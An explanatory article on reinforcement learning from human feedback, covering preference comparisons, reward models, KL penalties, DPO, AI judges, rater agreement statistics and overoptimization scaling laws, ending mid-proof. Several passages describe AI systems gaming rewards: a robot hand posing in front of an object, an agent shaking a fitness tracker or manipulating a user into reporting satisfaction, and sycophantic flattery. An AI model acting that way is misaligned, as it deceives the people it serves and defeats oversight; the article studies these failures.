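# Human feedback in AI alignment: can preference data be scaled without losing reliability?

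## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to give answers that people are likely to prefer. It uses preference data, records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers apply RLHF to language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It follows a much larger phase of training, in which a model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning by predicting the next word of existing text. Predicting text is a different goal from helping the person who typed a question, and preference data is one of the main tools developers have for training models to be helpful. But human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and people make mistakes, so it is an open question whether preference data can grow without becoming less reliable.

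Training on human preferences predates today's AI assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which looked better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, collected in under an hour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the technique to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and people preferred the resulting models' summaries to those the posters had written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the technique to general-purpose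 assistants, turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. AI companies still use human preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material.

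### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the model has just done. In a video game, the score can be the reward, but no one can write a formula for most of what people want from an assistant. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where any simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings risks rewarding behaviour that ruins the egg.

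Text summaries are a useful test because a formula can score them. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that a model trained on human comparisons predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE did, and that training towards that model's scores gave better summaries than training towards ROUGE.

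Developers could instead ask people to write good answers or to score the model's answers, but both methods have drawbacks. A person can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a jointed robot through one, or a good proof or poem without being able to write it. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty in their early experiments. A person's idea of "seven out of ten" drifts more than their judgement of which answer is better.

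### One comparison, followed through

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post in which a young man, nervous about his first ever date, asks for tips. He and the girl will cycle to the beach. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. Summary B muddles the story by describing a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", and adds that the writer is terrified. Suppose a rater (a person who judges model answers) reads the post and both summaries, follows instructions to judge how faithfully each would convey the post to someone who had not read it, and picks A.

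The dataset records the post, the two summaries and the fact that A won, but not the reason for the choice. On some interfaces, raters also score how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers usually reduce this score to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The winner isn't necessarily a good answer, because if both summaries were wrong, the less wrong one would still be recorded as preferred.

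Reading the post takes most of the rater's time, so it is efficient to collect several judgements from one reading. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgements because they share a prompt, a rater and the rater's mood. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep all pairs from one prompt together. For the same reason, any count of "comparisons" in this field may overstate the amount of independent data.

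Next comes the reward model, a model that gives each answer a score to stand in for human judgement. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

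P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The logistic function of the difference, 0.8, is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 69% of the time. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

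Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The rater picked A, so the penalty here is 0.37; if the rater had picked B, it would have been 1.17. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset. This pushes the scores of winners up and those of losers down, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong.

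The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both leaves the probability at 0.69, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes that every rater uses the same underlying scale of quality. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common fix, which multiplies the score difference by a number for each rater's reliability. A careful rater with a value of 2 would pick summary A 83% of the time, a careless one with 0.5 would pick it 60% of the time, and one with 0 would choose at random. Christiano and colleagues made a cruder adjustment. They assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even on easy cases, where the plain formula predicts almost no errors. This caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%.

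Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without a rater. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of their programs' interactions with the game or simulator. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were far from perfect, but they predicted a rater's choice about as well as a second rater would have. They predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

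The last step uses the reward model to train the policy, which is the assistant viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, for a long time usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. After many rounds, the policy generates more summaries like A.

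A policy trained on human preferences writes summaries unlike any that the raters saw, so developers often collect fresh comparisons on its answers. The benefit seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred a policy trained with continuous collection 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's summaries. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, continuous collection made no difference. Lambert reports that developers generally want labels on answers from a model closely related to the one being trained, but concedes that this need "is not well documented". If the need is real, preference data becomes less useful as models change, and part of any labelling budget goes on replacing it.

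### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model is accurate, at best, on the sort of answers it was trained on. If the policy may change without limit, training will find odd answers that score well for no good reason, the failure researchers call over-optimisation. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer, the policy receives

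R = r − β × log(p / p₀)

where r is the reward model's score, p the probability that the policy now gives the answer, p₀ the probability that the starting model gave it, and β a number that the developer chooses. Take summary A again, with its score of 1.2 and a β of 0.1. If training has made the summary ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 2.3, the penalty is 0.23, and the reward falls to 0.97. The further the policy drifts, the less it gains.

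The two forces balance in the best possible policy under this rule, where the odds of A against B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(0.8/β). That factor is 2.2 when β is 1 and nearly 3,000 when β is 0.1. The same human choice and the same reward model can therefore change an assistant slightly or drastically, depending on a setting that raters never see.

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, raters judged only the style of a text, and the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

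*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, scoring each answer by the change in its probability. This works because the balance just described can be solved for the reward. An answer's reward equals β × log(p / p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore needs only a single round of ordinary training, without PPO. It uses less compute, and Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumptions, as Liu and colleagues note, and it does not protect against bad labels.

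### Signals that do not come from raters

Developers can also replace human raters with a model. The preference labels, scores or critiques it produces are called AI feedback, and training on them is called RLAIF. The model that compares answers, called an AI judge, needs a standard, which may be a constitution (a written statement of principles that applies to all answers) or a rubric (a list of criteria for one prompt or task). People still write the principles and often the criteria, so they provide their judgement in a short text instead of through thousands of choices.

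Verifiable rewards need no human judgement at the moment of scoring, because an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a mathematics problem, determines whether the model succeeded. The same checks can produce preference pairs without human labelling. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the condition that every sentence starts with the letter g and once without it, then marks the version that meets the condition as the winner. A few lines of code can check the letter but not the quality of the poem. In *Lecture 8*, a talk that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer".

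Developers combine the signals in practice. Anthropic's system card mentions crowd workers and describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. The proportions used in current assistants are not public.

### Noise, bias and agreement

Labels can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. One is noise, which is random error that shrinks when labels are averaged. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three raters and 90% with nine. Fitting one reward model to many similar comparisons reduces noise in much the same way.

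Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging more labels does not remove it. If some feature of the answers misleads people so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right only 27% of the time, and adding raters makes the result worse. Ziegler and colleagues probably encountered this kind of bias in 2019. They had told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but had said nothing about copying. Copying sentences is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters seem to have looked for it as a quick check. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were copying whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Lambert lists other biases that pass from raters to models, including a preference for long answers and heavy formatting, and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes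 answers less accurate.

Researchers rarely know the right answer, so they measure reliability by how often raters agree. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The best-known version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that guessing would produce. If two raters agree on 63% of binary choices, and each picks either option half the time, chance gives 50%, so kappa is 0.13 divided by 0.5, or 0.26. Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on only about 60% of comparisons, but they were choosing the best of four texts, where guessing gives 25%, so their kappa was higher, at about 0.47. They agreed with the hired raters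 on 38% of comparisons in the sentiment task, which gives a kappa of 0.17.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to incomplete data. For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error.

None of these statistics measures correctness, because raters who share a bias will also agree closely with one another. Researchers can partly check for correctness by comparing raters' choices with those of people whose judgement they trust more, which they treat as gold labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and answered questions in a shared chat room. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This shows that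 the raters had absorbed the researchers' idea of a good summary, but not that Reddit users would share it.

### Three meanings of scaling

Scaling preference data can mean collecting more labels of the same sort, on familiar tasks and from similar raters, which addresses the problem of noise.

Scaling preference data can also mean moving to harder material. The contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 took three to five seconds over each choice, while a rater who compares two long computer programs may need hours and may still miss the flaw that matters. Even the early work already had trouble of this kind in the Atari game Qbert, where the method failed to get past the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were confusing to judge.

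Finally, scaling can mean covering more kinds of people and topics. InstructGPT's training labels came from about 40 contractors, and more than 96% of its prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Widening that group changes what counts as an error, because two careful raters from different backgrounds can disagree about a joke or a piece of political advice without either being wrong. A single reward model will fit some compromise between them. Liu and colleagues regard this as the central statistical difficulty, because before estimating a reward, someone has to decide whether it should represent the average rater, a particular group or each user separately.

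## Arguments for and against a lasting need for human feedback

Whether AI training will always need people depends on which job they are doing. For an assistant that advises users about headaches, someone sets the standard by deciding how cautious the advice should be and when a user should see a doctor. Contractors label pairs of answers by choosing the better one. If an AI judge takes over the labeling, staff check a sample of its verdicts. A neurologist supplies expert knowledge, such as the fact that two drugs in a fluent answer are dangerous together. Users report whether the headache went away.

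These jobs take very different amounts of human time. A small group can write a standard, while the work of labelling by hand grows with the amount of training data. Checking falls in between. If an AI judge is wrong 10% of the time, people can usually measure that rate to within about two percentage points by checking a random sample of 1,000 verdicts, whether the judge has produced 100,000 verdicts or 100 million. But the same sample has a nine in ten chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000 verdicts, which may be an error that causes harm. People have to search for rare errors deliberately, and start again with each new judge or kind of task.

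People who discuss "human feedback" in general often show that humans are needed for one of these jobs, then write as if they had shown a need for human labelling, the job that takes the most people.

### What people want is part of the target

Whether an assistant's answer is good depends partly on what people want. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) started from the premise that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules. By values they meant people's full set of detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness. Values are hard to separate from facts, and people often have sound intuitions but can't state the rule behind them. Irving and Askell therefore proposed asking people many questions about particular cases and training on the answers. In their view, a model can learn the patterns of the world from books and the internet, but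 it needs human answers to tell good patterns from bad.

A model trained on a wide range of human writing learns both how people comfort one another and how they swindle one another, so some human choice is needed to make it favour comforting. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how many such choices a model needs. In 2019, Irving and Askell could not rule out needing millions to tens of millions of short interactions with thousands to tens of thousands of people. They reasoned that more samples reduce noise and improve safety, so researchers who are unsure how many they need should aim for a lot. At the time, AI systems were far from being able to debate in ordinary language, and a model had to learn much of what makes a good answer from the labels themselves. A model that already has the concept of a good answer may need only enough labels to identify it.

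Irving and Askell also saw that a rater's quick choice is a poor guide to human values. They considered defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and warnings about their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. People define that target, but no rater can reach it. A model might one day predict it better than a rater's first impression does, but nobody could check the prediction directly, and Irving and Askell were unsure that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people.

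Some knowledge of what is right exists only within a community. One example is the trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In one community the correct amount may be at least half. An experimenter can learn this by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return. A model trained on text from elsewhere may get the answer wrong, so someone has to ask the community, though a modest survey may be enough.

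### Errors that an AI labeller passes on

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could fix, and fundamental ones, which call for something other than RLHF. Although they found many faults in human feedback, they argued that AI feedback still depends on people, because the models that give it learned from human data and because people control the prompts and the process. They also argued that AI feedback has a bootstrapping problem, because someone has to make sure an AI judge is aligned before it can align another model.

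Models' dependence on human data is little evidence about future labelling, because people have already written that text. Controlling the prompts is part of setting the standard. The bootstrapping problem is more serious. If a flawed model ranks the training answers for its successor, the successor may inherit the flaw, and questioning either model may not reveal it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves", and writes that humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values are good enough for people to trust its judgement.

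Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. These rates alone are weak evidence that AI feedback is unreliable, because people also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's raters did so about 27% of the time, though on a different task. It matters more whether the AI's errors are random noise or consistent bias, because a single model that labels a million pairs may apply the same bias to all of them.

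A defender of AI feedback can reply that people have a bootstrapping problem too, because someone has to check that the raters are reliable. Raters can also share a bias, as they probably did when they rewarded copied summaries in 2019. Developers can compare verdicts from several AI judges, but this helps only if the judges fail in different ways. Casper and colleagues recommend combining safety measures that have unrelated weaknesses, but warn that such measures may be hard to find. AI judges trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. Human checks can therefore be useful even if people make more mistakes than the model, as long as they make different ones.

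### Values that differ and change

Casper and colleagues argue that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and they class this as a fundamental limitation. Standard methods treat disagreement as noise, so the trained model favors the majority, and the formulas in the previous section show how strongly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score gap of about 0.41. With a β of 0.1, a model that started out giving both answers equally often will end up giving the blunt one 98% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same population makes the 60% estimate more precise, but the other 40% still almost never get the answer they prefer.

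This is a reason to ask more kinds of people, but Casper and colleagues argue that no technique can align one system with groups whose views conflict, even if it models groups separately or adapts to each user. They compare the problem to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be more acceptable to people than the alternatives.

Values also change, while a model's pretraining text stops at some date. Anthropic writes that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". A written standard has a related weakness, because it reflects the people who wrote it. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, a generally favourable forum review of Claude's constitution, asks whether an ordinary person in China or Iran should feel safe if an AI with that constitution gained a lot of power. The reviewer sees subtle "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised,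 rich and democratic) biases in it, especially a leaning towards one universal ethical system.

Developers can respond by revising the text or by letting the model adapt to its user, and neither requires a new batch of comparisons. But they still depend on surveys and users' reactions to find out when the text needs revising.

### A claim to be consulted

The argument from legitimacy is that people who have to live with an AI system may have a claim to shape it, even if a model could predict what they would say. Similarly, even a perfect forecast of an election would be no substitute for holding one. The discussion so far has covered human feedback only as a source of information, and a good enough predictor could replace it in that role.

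AI companies accept some version of this argument. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they did not. OpenAI has since said that such consultation helps keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped.

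More capable models do not weaken this claim, but it supports public involvement in setting the standard, not hired labelling. A contractor who applies a company's instructions represents nobody, and Casper and colleagues note that the InstructGPT team selected raters for agreement with its researchers. Current consultation is also limited, since the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objected that the document gives little context on how Anthropic incorporates it into training. Even if the public had written the constitution, it would have little control over the model without that information.

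### What models know before anyone labels

People who doubt the lasting need for human feedback can accept that values are too complex for simple rules, but argue that a language model doesn't need such rules. It has already learned much of what people mean by a word like "cruel" from the vast number of contexts in which the word appears in its training data. Anthropic relies on this learning in its constitution for Claude. Where the constitution uses an ethical term without further explanation, the company intends the ordinary meaning and wants Claude to draw on "the full richness and subtlety of human practice". A developer can then describe in one sentence behavior that might once have taken thousands of human comparisons to teach.

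This knowledge may affect behaviour as well as understanding. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that language models learn in pretraining to produce what people would write, and so inherit human tendencies, including kindness. He therefore considers a model's apparent niceness to be some evidence, with caveats, that it is nice. He expects these tendencies to weaken as more of a model's ability comes from trial and error.

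But a model can know what people value without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand what his victims care about. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them, and a policy can exploit the difference. A model that understands people better could do this more effectively. Knowledge from pretraining may therefore reduce the number of labels needed to convey a standard, while making it more important to check whether the model follows the standard.

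### Writing the principles down once

If a model understands ordinary moral language, people could write principles down and let the model apply them. Anthropic used to train Claude on a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, hoping Claude would generalise better to new situations. Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers in line with it and rank possible answers, and these rankings serve as preference labels. Fortune (2026) described a method in which Claude critiques and revises its own responses, "rather than relying solely on human feedback". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists earlier work in which AI systems supplied the rewards for control tasks without human involvement.

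How well such training works has to be tested by experiment. If it works, it can replace people in much of the labelling, but writing the principles once is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a user with a severe headache asks about taking more than the recommended dose of a painkiller. The model should respect an adult's choices but also avoid harm. Anthropic ranks being ethical above being helpful, but someone or something still has to decide how risky a dose must be before helping becomes unethical. Each time an AI judge decides such a case, it adds to the standard, much as court rulings add to the law. Unless people review some of these decisions, the standard can shift without anyone choosing the change.

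The companies also treat their documents as unfinished. Anthropic calls its constitution "a living document", expects to find mistakes in it and tells readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec substantially since 2024, using public feedback and what it learned from models in use. Human work moves from labelling to writing, revising and checking.

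### The ceiling on human judgement

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human ratings hold AI back. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that the rater underappreciates, so the rater's understanding limits its performance.

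An example from Casper and colleagues shows how training on comparisons can favour worse answers. Raters always see that answers of type A are worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise take them to be worth 0. The raters' own scores therefore average 4 for B and 1 for A, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training favours A.

Raters can also reward the wrong behavior. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand being trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image and could not tell whether the hand was grasping the object or just in front of it, so the hand learned to move in front of the object.

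Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

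Silver and Sutton argue against rating answers in advance, but they still want people to set goals and report results. Users would say whether a cake was tasty or how bad a headache still is, because such reports describe consequences. In the design they sketch, a user sets a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The system then adjusts how it combines these signals based on the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

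Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind are coming but thinks the plan for steering them will fail. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, a capable enough agent could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Using the user's feedback to choose among a hundred signals does not help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough. Silver and Sutton answer that a system could notice signs of human concern and correct its reward step by step, though they concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes's objection suggests that somebody other than the agent needs to check what the reward measures, but it is not an argument for human raters, since an agent could manipulate them as well.

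Grounded rewards also have more ordinary limits. A flaw in a contract may not show up for ten years. For a eulogy, the only outcome that counts is how people respond to it. And a user may be satisfied with advice that harms someone else.

The ceiling may also be higher than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people can judge work they could not produce. Irving and Askell described a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The user may have known neither fact but can follow the exchange. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the judgment of people above some threshold of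 judging ability and amplify the biases of those below it.

### Slow, costly and inconsistent raters

The practical case against human feedback is that raters work slowly, cost money and often contradict one another. Its supporters do not dispute this. Irving and Askell, for example, listed bias, lack of expertise and limited reasoning ability among the reasons people give wrong answers. Casper and colleagues add that paying per example rewards cutting corners, and that some workers now hand their tasks to chatbots, so the feedback no longer comes from a person.

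Some of these faults have remedies. Irving and Askell pointed to forecasting research in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training improved people's accuracy for a year or more. Developers can select and train raters in the same way. They can also set aside questions that people answer badly, and train the model to express uncertainty on them or leave them to further human discussion.

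Other faults remain even when raters are careful. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. This weakens the case for human labelling on difficult tasks, but it does not show that an AI judge would do better. Because human time is expensive, developers should spend it where a person's judgement adds most, which may be on checking or on setting the standard.

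### Evidence that would help to settle the question

An AI judge is usually an assistant whose own training included human preferences. If it labels well, developers may be able to stop collecting new human labels for that task, but they have not shown that they never needed the old ones. An experiment that scores labels by their agreement with human ratings also cannot show that AI labels are better than human ones, so the most useful tests compare both with known answers or later outcomes.

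No experiment can settle whether people have a right to be consulted. For the rest, the observations to look for differ by job.

| Job | Evidence that people could do less | Evidence that people must stay involved |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Models predict what different groups want, including on new questions, and the groups confirm the predictions | Groups reject the predictions, or their views change and models miss it |
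| Labelling | Policies trained on AI labels match those trained on human labels, by known answers or later outcomes | Policies trained on AI labels lean further in one direction with each generation |
| Checking AI labellers | AI judges find deliberately planted errors, including rare ones, at least as often as people do | People keep finding kinds of error that every AI judge missed |
| Supplying expert knowledge | Experts' corrections no longer improve results | Experts' corrections still improve results, especially on new problems |
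| Reacting as users | Automatic measures predict what users say months later about whether they benefited | The measures improve while users report no benefit, or harm |

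## What statistical theory says about adding more labels

More labels reduce some errors and leave others unchanged. Theory can quantify both kinds, but only with an assumption about the errors. The simplest is that raters make mistakes independently. Even then, each further rater helps less than the one before. If each rater is right 70% of the time, going from one rater to three raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 70% to about 78%, and going to five raises it to about 84%. When ratings are averaged, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many.

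### Raters who share mistakes

Raters are not independent if the same feature of an answer misleads several of them. Suppose that raters give each answer a mark, that one rater's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error in the average mark of k raters then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding raters reduces the variance of their average label, but only down to a limit set by ρ, the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.2, five raters bring the variance down to 36% of a single rater's and 100 raters bring it to about 21%, but no number of raters can bring it below 20%. Five raters with independent errors would reach 20%. A developer may therefore gain more from finding raters who make different mistakes than from hiring more of the same kind. For example, with ten raters and a ρ of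 0.2, the variance is 28% of a single rater's. Doubling the number of raters lowers it to 24%, while halving ρ lowers it to 19%.

Many labels from one AI judge are the extreme case, with ρ close to 1. Repeated verdicts on the same pair differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini flipped 8% of its verdicts with this randomness switched on. Taking the majority of ten verdicts per pair would remove much of that variation, but none of the errors the model makes every time.

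### How many human labels a biased judge is worth

Developers often want to estimate a single number, such as how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, which equals its variance plus the square of its bias. If people choose A about half the time, one human label has a variance of 0.25, and the average of n labels has a variance of 0.25/n. If an AI judge favours A by 5 percentage points more than people do, unlimited AI labels eliminate the variance but leave a squared bias of 0.05², or 0.0025. An average of 100 unbiased human labels has the same mean squared error.

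A million labels from this judge therefore give an estimate about as accurate as 100 human labels would. The equivalent is 625 human labels if the bias is 2 points, and 25 if it is 10 points. A team that can afford only 50 human labels would still do better with the AI judge that is off by 5 points. The calculation assumes that the human labels are unbiased. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people prefer and the raters are a random sample of those people. If the aim is to learn which answer is correct, human raters may be biased too.

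A judge's rate of agreement with people does not reveal its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate a model's score by up to 10 points if all its mistakes favor the model, or by nothing if they cancel out. Because the bias can differ between models, such a judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their ranking would require agreement above 99%.

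They also prove that when models are more accurate than the judge, the judge can rank them in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge disagrees with those extra correct answers and counts them as mistakes, so it gives X a score of 95 and Y a score of 90, although Y is better. More questions of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

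### When training outruns the reward model

A reward model's errors do more harm in training than in measurement, because training pushes a model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers had often seen this over-optimisation, but human labels cost too much for them to measure it in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the true standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

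They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gain in gold reward followed

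best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how useful the proxy is at the start, and β measures how quickly its errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gain reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at a distance of α/(2β), so halving β doubles the maximum gain if α stays the same. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

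More data also helped, though the gains followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and all improved beyond that point. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, but training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. The KL penalty did no more for the gold reward than stopping training early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

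Random noise alone does not easily explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores one point higher is then, on average, half a point better. Training would raise the true reward by half as much as the proxy score, but it would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise does not follow a bell curve or the proxies have other kinds of error. The gold model labelled every pair in line with its own scores, so the proxies erred even though their labels were correct.

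Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

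### A law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a formula. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, which is how far the developer lets the policy move from its starting point. The largest achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

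√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a developer short of either comparisons or KL budget gains nothing from increasing the other.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the policy picks an answer from a large pool. The answers' true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. This fraction, the overlap parameter, represents how much one prompt's comparisons help with another. The developer chooses M pairs to compare without knowing which prompt will come next.

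One half of the proof limits how far a policy with KL budget K can raise the average reward above the starting policy's. The rewards of the starting policy's answers have a spread of σ around their average. A standard inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This bound is smallest when t equals √(2K)/σ, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K).

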